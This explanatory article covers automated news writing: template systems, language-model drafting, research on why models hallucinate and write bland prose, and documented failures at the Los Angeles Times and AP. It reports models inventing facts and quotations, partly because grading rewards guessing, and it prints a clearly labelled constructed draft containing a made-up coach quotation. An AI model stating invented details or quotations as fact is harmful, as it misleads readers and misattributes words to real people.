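# AI-written short news stories: factual errors, generic phrasing and the limits of automated journalism

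## What a short news story contains and how machines write one

Automated journalism uses software to write news. Since about 2010, publishers have used it for short items in a standard format, such as earnings reports, match reports and earthquake alerts, and more recently for summaries of longer articles. Each item is roughly 50 to 400 words long and reports one event or figure.

Two kinds of software write short news stories. A template system puts data into sentences, using sentences and rules that people wrote in advance. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Journalists who covered the early template systems mostly judged the prose poor or at best good enough, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016). The other persistent complaint is about errors. Templates and language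 models fail for different reasons, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

### What a short item has to do

The opening paragraph, or lead, states the news. *Leads and Nut Grafs*, a journalism course text by Zamith, lists the questions it should answer: who, what, when, where, why and how. A lead rarely has room for all six answers, so the rest go in the next paragraph, the "nut graf", which also explains why the event matters. The remaining facts follow in descending order of importance, so that a reader who stops early has still read the most important ones. Journalists call this arrangement the inverted pyramid.

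Much of the work of writing a short news story is choosing which facts to include. In Boston University's *Elements of a Hard News Article* (2024), students get six facts about a meeting of the Champaign City Council and 25 words for a lead. The council met on Tuesday at its usual place, with a property tax proposal on the agenda, and passed the proposal 9-0. The tax will bring in $5,229,000, up 4.8 percent, and will cost the owner of a $75,000 home about $345. A lead saying that the council met at its usual place would be accurate but contain no news. Even the $345 means little until readers learn what the same owner paid last year, which is not among the six facts. Editors use the term "news judgement" for the skill of deciding which fact is the story and what readers need in order to understand it.

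Human writers also sometimes put the main news too late in a story. Adweek's *The End Is Near* describes a university's recap of a baseball game its team lost. The writer didn't mention the opposing pitcher's perfect game (no batter reached base) until the seventh of eight paragraphs.

A news item also needs attribution, which means naming who said or established a claim. Boston University asks for it whenever a writer quotes someone directly, indirectly or in part. The 2008 edition of Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* says attribution lets readers assess how reliable the material is. It also warns against wording that overstates the facts, since what a writer calls a "surge" in a share price may be quite a modest rise.

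A software-written earnings story that the Associated Press (AP) published in January 2015 combines these elements compactly. Columbia Journalism Review's guide reprints it in full. Apple had net income of $18.02 billion, or $3.06 a share. The story provides context by adding that analysts had expected $2.60, since few readers could otherwise tell whether $3.06 was good. It attributes the forecasts to Zacks Investment Research, gives revenue and the company's own outlook, and ends with the share price. It does not explain why Apple did so much better than expected.

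The text runs to about 150 words and contains a dozen figures. One wrong number matters more here than in a long feature, because that number could be the whole point of the item. Padding also does more harm at this length, since a 20-word sentence of general remarks would take up about an eighth of the space. Boston University advises writers to stop when the information runs out, without adding a concluding paragraph.

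### From a score to a story

The data feed for an invented high school football game between Riverton and Lakeside contains the team names, the day (Friday) and the points scored in each quarter.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverton | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Lakeside | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A template system begins with arithmetic. Riverton won by seven. The running score was 7-0 after one quarter, 14-14 at halftime, still 14-14 after three quarters, and 21-14 at the end. The program then tests a list of possible angles in a fixed order, which might look like this:

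- If the margin is 28 points or more, use the lead for a rout.
- If the teams were level after three quarters and only the winner scored in the fourth, use the lead for a late winner.
- In all other cases, use the lead that gives the plain result.

The Riverton match fails the test for a rout and passes the test for a late winner. That selects a sentence with slots in it: WINNER beat LOSER SCORE in high school football on DAY, breaking a LEVEL SCORE tie in the fourth quarter. Further rules pick a sentence for each remaining quarter. The program fills the slots and sends the result to the newspaper's publishing system, either as a draft or straight to the site:

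> **Riverton beats Lakeside on fourth-quarter score**
>
> Riverton beat Lakeside 21-14 in high school football on Friday, breaking a 14-14 tie in the fourth quarter. Riverton led 7-0 after the first quarter. Lakeside outscored Riverton 14-7 in the second to tie the game by halftime, and neither team scored in the third.

Every claim in that text follows from the feed. The text leaves out the scorers, the venue and what the result meant for either team's season because the feed doesn't include them. The feed also doesn't show whether Riverton came from behind. The quarter totals fit a game in which Lakeside led 14-7 during the second quarter, or one in which Riverton led 14-0 before Lakeside scored. A careful template author would therefore include a "comeback" sentence only if the feed also gave the order of scoring.

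Working systems use richer data and more rules, but the method is the same. Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automated Content Production*, divides it into three stages. Document planning determines what to include and in what order, and here it produced the lead about the late winner. Microplanning selects the wording, such as "beat" or "edged", and can block a verb the text has already used. Realization handles grammar, such as plurals and verb agreement.

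The rules contain a lot of editorial opinion. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist and then chief technology officer of the sports-writing company Narrative Science, explained some of them in an interview with Paskin (2010), in *The Future of Journalism?*. His team sorted plays by whether they changed the score or the lead, then matched the game to an angle such as an upset, a rout or a back-and-forth contest. Some facts were compulsory, such as the pitcher's performance in a baseball story. The margin that counted as a blowout differed between high school, college and professional football, partly to avoid embarrassing teenagers. One client, the Big Ten Network, asked for something nice about Big Ten teams even when they lost to teams from outside the conference.

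Because people write all of this beforehand, they can test it before using it. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) lists complete control and auditability as the advantages of rule-based systems, and the labour of writing and debugging the rules as their disadvantage. But people can't write rules for events they don't foresee, and no rule can report an event that isn't in the data. *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?* (Gordon, 2009) gives an example from baseball. During a Chicago Cubs playoff game in 2003, a spectator grabbed a foul ball that the fielding side might have turned into an out, but a box score doesn't record what spectators do. Similarly, if Riverton's coach had announced his retirement on the field on Friday night, the template would have produced the same accurate paragraphs without mentioning it.

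### From StatsMonkey to RADAR

Columbia Journalism Review's guide traces the technique back almost half a century, to weather forecasting, where one program ranked a forecasting model's outputs by importance and assembled a bulletin from about eighty stock phrases. Financial news services later used similar methods to turn company releases into instant alerts.

Sports reporting followed in the spring of 2009, when journalism and computer science students at Northwestern University built StatsMonkey, a program that wrote baseball stories. According to Gordon, who helped lead the class, it found the turning points using statistics on how much each play changed the chance of winning, then chose among a limited set of narratives, such as a pitchers' duel. Narrative Science, founded in 2010, licensed the software. Its chief executive told BusinessWeek, in remarks that Northwestern University reprinted,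 that the stories had "no human author and no human editing". But Hammond told Paskin that staff read every story when the company took on a new sport or format, and stopped once they had dealt with the glitches.

The Los Angeles Times had a person check its automated earthquake stories before publication. Ken Schwencke, a programmer and reporter there, began work in 2011 on Quakebot, which ran US Geological Survey data through preset questions about an earthquake's size, place and depth and saved a short draft. A 4.4 magnitude quake woke him at 6:27 a.m. on March 17, 2014, and he checked the waiting draft and published it at 6:30, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday’s quake* (2014). Quakebot later published false alarms despite the human check.

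AP used the method on a much larger scale. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, its business desk chose a handful of storylines for earnings reports, and developers at Automated Insights turned them into code for the company's Wordsmith software. Zacks supplied the figures. In AP's 2014 announcement, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford promised up to 4,400 stories a quarter, each 150 to 300 words long, compared with about 300 stories written by reporters. Production began in July 2014, with journalists checking each story against the company's press release. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that the stories were going directly to the wire by October. Speed was part of the appeal. When NPR raced one of its reporters against Wordsmith on results from the restaurant chain Denny's, the software took two minutes and the reporter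 just over seven.

RADAR (Reporters and Data and Robots), a British service set up by the Press Association (now PA Media) and the startup Urbs Media, applied templates to local news. A data reporter takes a government dataset with figures for each area, finds the story in it, researches the national background and writes an article with alternative phrases for cases such as a rise or fall in the local figure. Software from the company Arria then produces a version for each place. One version opened by reporting that 18 people died and 162 were seriously injured on Shropshire's roads in 2017.

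Automation is attractive because a few reporters can produce thousands of stories. Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019) describes five reporters who each write about two templates a week, with each template yielding about 200 local stories. That makes about 2,000 stories a week, or 8,000 a month, well below the upper figure of 30,000 a month given in PA Media Group's *Trial of automated news service underway* when a closed pilot with 35 titles began in late 2017. RADAR opened to every local title in Britain in June 2018, according to Tobitt's *Press Association trial of ‘robot-written’ story service now open* (2018).

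An October 2018 audit by RADAR found that print titles reworked about half of its stories and online titles perhaps one in five, while the publisher JPI Media ran 95 percent of them with only minor changes. Editors interviewed for *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms* (Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling, 2023) valued the service because they were always short of copy; one said the stories needed only a "minimal amount" of creation. A bad sentence in a template can therefore reach the public in some 200 versions, many of which no local journalist has revised. Readers have found RADAR's stories harder to understand than ones written without automation, according to City St George's, University of London.

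### The language-model route

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving newsrooms software that could draft a story about anything without a template. CNET, a technology site, was already publishing machine-written articles by then and soon had to correct many of them. In 2023, the Associated Press issued guidance that barred staff from using ChatGPT for publishable content and told them to treat the output of any such tool as "unvetted source material".

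Other publishers adopted AI faster. Digiday's *Media Briefing* lists AI-assisted reporters, new publishing systems and The Independent's Bulletin, a news product it describes as entirely AI-produced. By July 2026, AP had loosened its rules. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may now use AI for translation, document summaries, headlines and story summaries if a journalist reviews everything.

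Templates are still in use. A local paper in Argentina has published template-written football reports since 2022. The Reuters Institute's *How a local paper in Argentina uses AI* quotes the supplier's objection to machine learning: "you can never guarantee the facts are in there".

A language model writes a draft from a prompt, an instruction that may come with notes, data or someone else's article. A journalist may then revise the draft before publication, which is known as post-editing, or the newsroom may publish it unchanged. Because the sentences aren't written in advance, no one can test them before the model produces them. How much can go wrong depends heavily on what the prompt contains, and newsroom uses fall into four groups.

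When a journalist pastes the Riverton table into a language model and asks for 80 words, the draft will probably read more smoothly than the template's version. It may also say that Riverton "rallied" to win, or credit the last touchdown to a quarterback, because match reports usually contain such details, though the table supports neither claim. A fluent statement that is false or that the source material does not support is called a hallucination.

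When a model rewrites a press release or article, its source is prose, often written by someone with an interest in the story. Suppose a school's press release quotes the coach calling Riverton's defence the best in the county, and the model's draft refers to "Riverton, whose defence is the county's best". The model has dropped the speaker, so the newspaper now states the coach's boast as fact. This error, called attribution drift, is easy to overlook because the words are in the source.

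Older software often summarised a document by extraction, copying out its most representative sentences. A language model usually composes new sentences, which Diakopoulos calls abstractive summarization. Summarising requires news judgement, because most of the material has to be left out. A summary of a long match report could give every score correctly but omit that a player left in an ambulance.

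**Writing with no source.** The prompt contains only a request for a report of Riverton's win. The model has no other information about the match, so any scorer, crowd detail or quotation in the draft is a guess based on what such reports usually contain. An editor has no source to check the draft against and would have to report the story from scratch.

When source documents or data exist, the usual precaution is grounding, which means giving them to the model and telling it to write from them. An editor can then compare the draft with the sources, but the model can still add material that isn't in them.

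A text that stays within its source material is faithful, but it can still be false. If someone at the ground typed the wrong score into the feed, the Riverton template would reproduce it and the newspaper would print the error. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, Philana Patterson, the editor in charge of AP's earnings stories, says that after testing, pretty much the only remaining errors came from numbers entered incorrectly at the start.

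A statement can also be true but unsupported by the data. A language model may add that Riverton won "in front of its home crowd" and be right. The statement is still a hallucination because the table gives no venue, and an editor who has only the table cannot tell whether it is true.

Checking an item against its source will not catch every flaw, either. "Riverton battled to a hard-fought victory" contradicts nothing in the table, but it would fit most close games. This is generic phrasing, wording that fits many stories because it has few names, figures or other details. In a fifty-word item, it leaves less room for information.

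## Why a fluent text can be false and bland

A language model can turn the Riverton table into a fluent report that contains false claims, empty phrases or both. These faults have different causes, but both result from how developers train the model.

### Likely text and true text

Suppose a draft so far reads "Tied 14-14 after three quarters, Riverton". The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The figures here are invented for illustration:

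| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| rallied | 35% |
| scored | 25% |
| took | 20% |
| pulled | 10% |
| all other words | 10% |

The software typically picks the next word at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the draft and repeats the calculation with the longer text. So about one draft in three will say that Riverton "rallied". Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives the probability of the whole story.

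The model gets its probabilities from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training software hides the next word of a real text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that follows, and adjusts the model to make that word more likely. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. If half the match reports in the training data have a coach's quotation in the fourth paragraph, the model predicts best by giving an opening quotation mark a probability of about one half at that point. Even if all of those quotations are genuine, the model will still produce quotations for matches where it has none to copy.

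Match reports are awkward training material because they include facts that are not in the box score. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) categorized these facts in 30 human-written basketball reports and found that history was the largest category. The paper argues that this extra content leads systems trained on the reports to invent facts. *Map&Make* (2025) found the same kinds of content in that collection, including recent form, winning streaks and upcoming fixtures. Reporters had other sources for these details, which are not available to a model trained to write the report from the box score alone.

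The draft below is a constructed example of what a model might write if given the Riverton table and asked for 200 words. Bold marks claims the table does not support, and italics mark wording that would fit almost any close game.

> Riverton **rallied** past Lakeside 21-14 on Friday **night**, scoring the only points of the fourth quarter **to delight a packed home crowd**.
>
> Riverton *came out strong*, taking a 7-0 lead in the first quarter. Lakeside answered with 14 points in the second, and the teams went into halftime tied at 14. **Both defences tightened** after the break, and neither side scored in the third quarter.
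>
> *With the game on the line*, Riverton **put together a long drive and punched in the winning touchdown with four minutes left**. **Lakeside had chances to level the score but could not find a way through.** **A late interception sealed the victory.**
>
> **"I'm so proud of how these kids fought," the Riverton head coach said. "They never stopped believing in each other."**
>
> *It was a hard-fought contest between two determined teams. Riverton showed composure when it mattered most, while Lakeside proved a worthy opponent and can take plenty of positives from its performance. High school football is about heart, and both sides showed plenty of it. For the players, families and fans, it was a night to remember. Riverton will look to carry this momentum into* **next week's game***, while Lakeside will aim to bounce back.*

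Only about 50 of the 200 words report what is in the table. "Rallied" implies a comeback, but Riverton was not behind at the end of any quarter. "Touchdown" is a safer guess, although seven points could also come from a field goal and two safeties. The quotation is the most serious fault because it attributes invented words to a real person. A less obvious fault is "Both defences tightened", which gives a cause for the scoreless third quarter when dropped passes or heavy rain could equally have caused it.

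### The link between writing and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a language model would make false statements even if its training text contained no errors. They connect writing to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, which the authors set at one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that, for any model:

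> error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The proof treats the test's two kinds of mistake separately. When the model wrongly accepts an error as valid, that error is at least twice as probable in the model's own writing as in the test, which explains the factor of two. When the model wrongly rejects a valid statement, it has given that statement too little probability to pass the threshold. A well-calibrated model must still give the statements below the threshold, taken together, their proper share of the probability. The few valid statements among them can hold very little of that share, so most of it goes to errors.

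The bound is informative only when errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Dates meet the first condition, since a birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score, so training should already have made that correction.

### Facts that appear only once

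The size of the bound depends on how hard the classification is. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to recognise errors in words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a particular person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones.

Kalai and Vempala had already worked on this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They used an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed: the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be something new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. When 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.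 The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is:

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share of examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent and 364 wrong answers per question, the correction terms lower the bound by about two percentage points, leaving a minimum of 18 percent minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the term involving N lowers it by about 90 points, which makes the bound useless.

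The theorem assumes that:

- the training text contains no errors;
- each question has one correct answer, random and unrelated to the answers to other questions;
- there is only one way to write that answer;
- questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* predicts more errors when the training text is faulty or a fact has several possible wordings. But it rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound allows this because such a program would be badly calibrated, so δ would be large.

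The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed between versions of the argument. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original framework had no prompts and no notion of truth. The framework counted a statement as a fact if it belonged to the range of documents that the training text came from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly reported a match that Wikipedia doesn't mention. The 2025 version divides statements into valid ones and errors, which is closer to what an editor cares about.

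Local news is full of facts that appear in a model's training data once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give obituaries and town meeting notes as likely sources of such facts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of their work, published in *Nature*. National capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. Friday's match at Riverton may be reported in only one local paper, and if it took place after the model's training ended, the training data contains no report of it.

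The singleton rate sets only a minimum for errors, so a low rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. References to books and articles, for example, tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. One suggested explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 percent chance of naming Riverton's last scorer correctly, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average minus 0.4, so abstaining would score higher.

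Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. The *Nature* version adds an experiment on 4,326 short factual questions with four models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a one-point penalty for errors, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers put the scoring rules in the question and let the models use their two answers accordingly, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tried, including no penalty.

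The experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage a useful fix. It doesn't measure how much of the false text in current models comes from this incentive. Measuring that would require training models under different scoring rules. News writing also differs from a quiz, because a writer who lacks a fact can usually leave it out without comment. There is still an incentive to invent details if graders prefer a draft with a lively quotation from a coach and can't tell that the quotation is made up.

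### When the prompt supplies the facts

Newsrooms often give a model the facts, and then only part of this argument applies. The general bound still does, because it has a version for prompts, and a prompt can contain a box score. The singleton bound doesn't apply to facts in the prompt, because it requires answers that nobody could work out from the question. Once the prompt contains "21-14", the final score is no longer an arbitrary fact. The model can copy it, and training can teach copying regardless of how often Riverton's score appeared in the training text.

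Even with the source in the prompt, a model must still distinguish faithful sentences from unfaithful ones, which is easy for a final score and harder for a long legal judgment. Calculations can also go wrong when the prompt contains every number. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with several models that miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the word was in the prompt.

A model can still only guess at anything the source omits. The table contains none of the coach's words, so any quotation from the coach would be a guess. The report should leave quotations out, but a well-calibrated pretrained model will include them about as often as the reports it learned from. Further training can reduce that tendency. The theorems assume good calibration, which suits pretrained models, but newsrooms use models with further training, so the bound can't give an error rate for a newsroom tool.

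An experiment with real documents fits this reading. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools documents about the legal dispute over TikTok in the United States and asked reporting questions. The tools described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, or turned a senator's opinion into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. These errors were more common than invented names or numbers, although several errors involved made-up quotations. Kalai's theory allows for the second kind of error, attribution drift, since any unfaithful sentence can count as an error, but it doesn't explain why attribution in particular should disappear.

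### Why the wording is so typical

A stock phrase like "a hard-fought contest" can be bland without being false, so blandness needs its own explanation. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the two faults as separate kinds of miscalibration. A model hallucinates when its confidence doesn't match the correctness of its claims, and it homogenizes when its answers cover too little of the range of good ones. They offer this distinction as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim a single cause.

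Developers usually train a pretrained model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these ratings favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they've seen before and what is easy to read.

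To test the idea, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers modelled the helpfulness rating as the answer's real usefulness plus a weight, α, times the logarithm of the answer's probability under a pretrained model. In this model, a positive α means that raters reward predictable text for its own sake. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Part of α could instead reflect differences in quality, because predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised than equally correct alternatives.

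The effect on the model follows from the standard mathematics of preference tuning. Among equally useful answers, tuning raises each one's original probability to the power γ and then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The power is γ = 1 + α/β, where β sets how strongly the procedure holds the tuned model close to the original. Since α is positive, γ is greater than one, and likely answers gain at the expense of unlikely ones. The table applies the formula to three ways of describing Riverton's win, with invented starting probabilities and on the assumption that raters find all three equally useful:

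| Phrase | Before tuning | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hard-fought win | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| a narrow win | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| a seven-point win | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

The only phrase containing a figure almost disappears. That needn't happen to every detail, because the formula uses the probability of an answer given the prompt. If the prompt contains a score, the report is likely to include it. Typicality bias should therefore affect the words around the supplied facts more than the facts themselves.

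Another explanation, proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, is that the penalty controlled by β makes tuned models give too much weight to majority opinions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training on 15 tasks, including summarizing news articles. One version, trained on reasoning examples from just two other models, lost 62 percent of its variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percent during preference tuning. A version trained on broader examples lost 38 percent and then 23 percent. Preference tuning reduced variety most on summarization and code-reasoning tasks, where the broader version had kept much of its variety until then.

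The study supports Zhang and colleagues on summaries but suggests that, overall, the choice of training examples matters at least as much. It also found that variety of vocabulary held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. Sixteen answers to one prompt might make the same point in different words.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) measured the predictability of very short fiction from two small open models. They used an unrelated pretrained model to score how surprising each piece of text was. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores by 9 percent for one model and 25 percent for the other, and preference tuning lowered them no further. On this measure, most of the predictability came from imitating example answers, before the preference stage that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. But the study tested fiction rather than news, and both models are far smaller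 than the ones newsrooms use.

Training doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can be more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset. Typicality bias seems to contribute to bland wording, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main cause.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer directly. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. Neither method would help much with Riverton, because five varied reports based on the same table would contain no more information than one.

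### Padding from thin input

The template's report of the Riverton match covered nearly everything in the table in 45 words. A model told to write 200 words has to fill another 155 with almost no further facts from the table. It can repeat figures, add general remarks or invent details, and the constructed draft did the last two. A reporter who needed more material could phone the coach.

In published match reports of 200 words, the later paragraphs usually add information because the reporter had more to tell. A model trained on such reports is therefore likely to continue a half-finished one with another detail, even when it has no more facts to report. If further training discourages invention, the model can still reach the target length with sentences such as "it was a night to remember", which make no checkable claim. A stricter instruction not to invent anything could therefore produce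 a blander text, unless it also permits a shorter one.

Longer answers contain a larger share of errors even when the subject has plenty of material. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked a model for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5 percent of the claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at around 500. A longer text also makes more claims, so the number of errors grows faster than the error rate. If the number of claims doubled with the number of words, the 200-word biography would contain nearly three times as many errors as the 100-word one. The biographies weren't written from a thin data table, as match reports are, so the figures are only a rough guide.

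### How template errors differ

A template system can't invent a quotation. Its errors come from bad data or a case nobody foresaw. Suppose lightning had stopped the Riverton match after the third quarter with the score at 14-14, and the feed recorded a zero for each team in the fourth. A template with no rule for abandoned games would report a 14-14 draw and add that neither team scored in the fourth quarter. Every number would match the feed, but readers would think the teams had played to the end.

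A template repeats a mistake whenever the same conditions arise, but one correction fixes all future stories. A language model may write "rallied" in one draft and "scored" in the next from identical data, so there is no single rule to correct. It will also usually reproduce a wrong score in the feed, as a template would, and it adds errors of its own. The model is better at handling unforeseen cases. If someone adds a note about lightning to the prompt, the model can put it in the lead, whereas the template has no place for it.

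In *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (2019), people checked sentences from basketball reports against the box scores. Sentences from a template system contained more supported facts than those from the neural systems or human reporters, and very few claims that the data contradicted. The comparison with the reporters is a little unfair, since they also used information from outside the box scores. The neural systems were far weaker than today's language models.

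### Predictions that evidence can check

These explanations lead to several expectations about real news items:

- Supplying a source should sharply reduce invented names, figures and quotations. The errors that remain should mostly concern causes, motives, significance and attribution. If models often garble figures that are plainly in the prompt, the problem lies in reading the source and not in missing facts.
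- Without a source, models should make more errors about one-off local events than about facts that many texts repeat.
- With the same data, a longer target should produce more unsupported claims, more generic wording or both. Permission to stop early should reduce them.
- Template errors should recur in every story with the same conditions, and an editor should be able to trace each one to a data entry or a missing rule. A language model's errors should vary between drafts written from the same input.
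- More accurate models need not write less generic prose. If human preferences are the main cause of typical wording, the change should appear mostly during preference tuning. If it appears earlier, as it did in Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories, developers would do better to change the example answers.

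## Published stories that failed

Corrections, editors' notes and reporting by rival outlets document how published machine-written stories have failed. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure occurs, and sometimes how it happens. The known cases aren't a random sample of published stories, so they can't be used to estimate how often each type of failure occurs.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a list of AI mistakes and scandals in the trade publication Press Gazette, which asks readers to email any that are missing. On September 18, 2026, it had 18 entries for 2026, ten for 2025, none for 2024 and two for 2023. It omits a 2024 ESPN match report that left out a famous player's farewell, and sports reports with unfilled placeholders that Gannett's newspapers ran in 2023. The high count for 2026 could reflect wider use of AI, closer scrutiny or more errors per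 story, and a list of cases isn't enough to tell which. Many of the entries concern fake freelancers and opinion pieces, which raise different questions from short news stories.

Someone also has to notice a failure before it can appear on any list. Any reader can spot a nonsensical phrase in a match report, but spotting a wrong halftime score requires having followed the match. Small errors rarely get their own story. Columbia Journalism Review mentions in passing that evening roundups at the Sacramento Bee, written with an AI tool from its owner McClatchy, had mixed up the days of the week. If two newspapers each publish 100 faulty stories, and readers catch half of them at one and one in fifty at the other, the public record will show 50 failures at the first and two at the second.

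### An old earthquake and a stock split

At about 4:30 p.m. on June 21, 2017, the Los Angeles Times reported that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had struck near Santa Barbara. Nobody had felt anything, according to LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925*. The report described a real earthquake that wrecked the city in June 1925 and killed 13 people, as noted in BBC News' *California earthquake alarm sounded*.

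Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were using new information to relocate the epicentre of the 1925 earthquake. Their update appeared correctly on the US Geological Survey's web pages, but in the survey's email system the year changed to 2025, and the server sent subscribers an alert as if for a new earthquake. Quakebot, the newspaper's template system, inserted the details from the alert into its prewritten story.

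The date given for the earthquake was eight years in the future, so a rule to reject future dates would have stopped the story. The earthquake also never appeared on the survey's website, and the survey's automated emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). Few other news organisations acted on the alert.

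A spokesperson for the newspaper told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every Quakebot story before publication and that the Geological Survey is the stories' only source. But the newspaper also described the tweet announcing the earthquake as "automated", so either an editor missed the year or some of Quakebot's output went out without review.

The Times had marked the article as erroneous by 4:55 p.m. It deleted the tweet and later added an explanation of the software fault. The Geological Survey acknowledged the false alarm on Twitter soon after the alert, but took about an hour to email a correction to subscribers, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). A program that read only the emails would have received no signal to withdraw the story during that hour. The survey told iMediaEthics that a person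 would now have to confirm such alerts.

In the Quakebot case one field of the data was wrong, but the figures behind a faulty Associated Press (AP) story in 2015 were probably all correct when someone first recorded them. On July 15 the AP's automated story about Netflix's results had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", although the company had beaten them. The story compared earnings of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents, while other outlets gave the forecast as 4 cents, according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*. Business Insider's *Humans* points to a second error in the same story, which reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71 percent since the start of the year when they had more than doubled.

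Netflix had just carried out a seven-for-one stock split, which would explain both errors. The split turned each old share into seven new ones, each worth a seventh as much. The 6 cents was for a new share, while the forecast and the January share price were apparently still for old ones.

| | Old and new shares mixed | New shares only |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and forecast | 6 cents against 32 cents | 6 cents against about 4.6 cents |
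| Share price, January to July | about $338 to $98, a fall of 71% | about $48 to $98, a doubling |

The January price in the table is inferred from the reported 71 percent fall and the price of about $98 after the split. The inferred price is plausible, which supports the explanation, but AP had not confirmed the cause when Lou Ferrara, its vice president for business news, spoke to Fusion. Ferrara said that if the software had used wrong numbers, this was "no different than when a human makes an error". He added that automation had significantly reduced the number of errors, and that AP was producing up to 3,700 of these reports a quarter. AP corrected the story. Fusion and Business Insider credited a Twitter user for the tip.

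An AP reporter also covered the story that day, which allows a rough comparison. The reporter's version, Associated Press' *Netflix delivers strong 2Q with 3.3 million more customers* (2015), correctly put earnings two cents a share above forecasts. But it needed a correction too. According to Liedtke's *Correction*, the story had dated the split to the previous week, but trading in the new shares began only that Wednesday. Both the reporter and the software made errors because of the split, but the software's error reversed the news.

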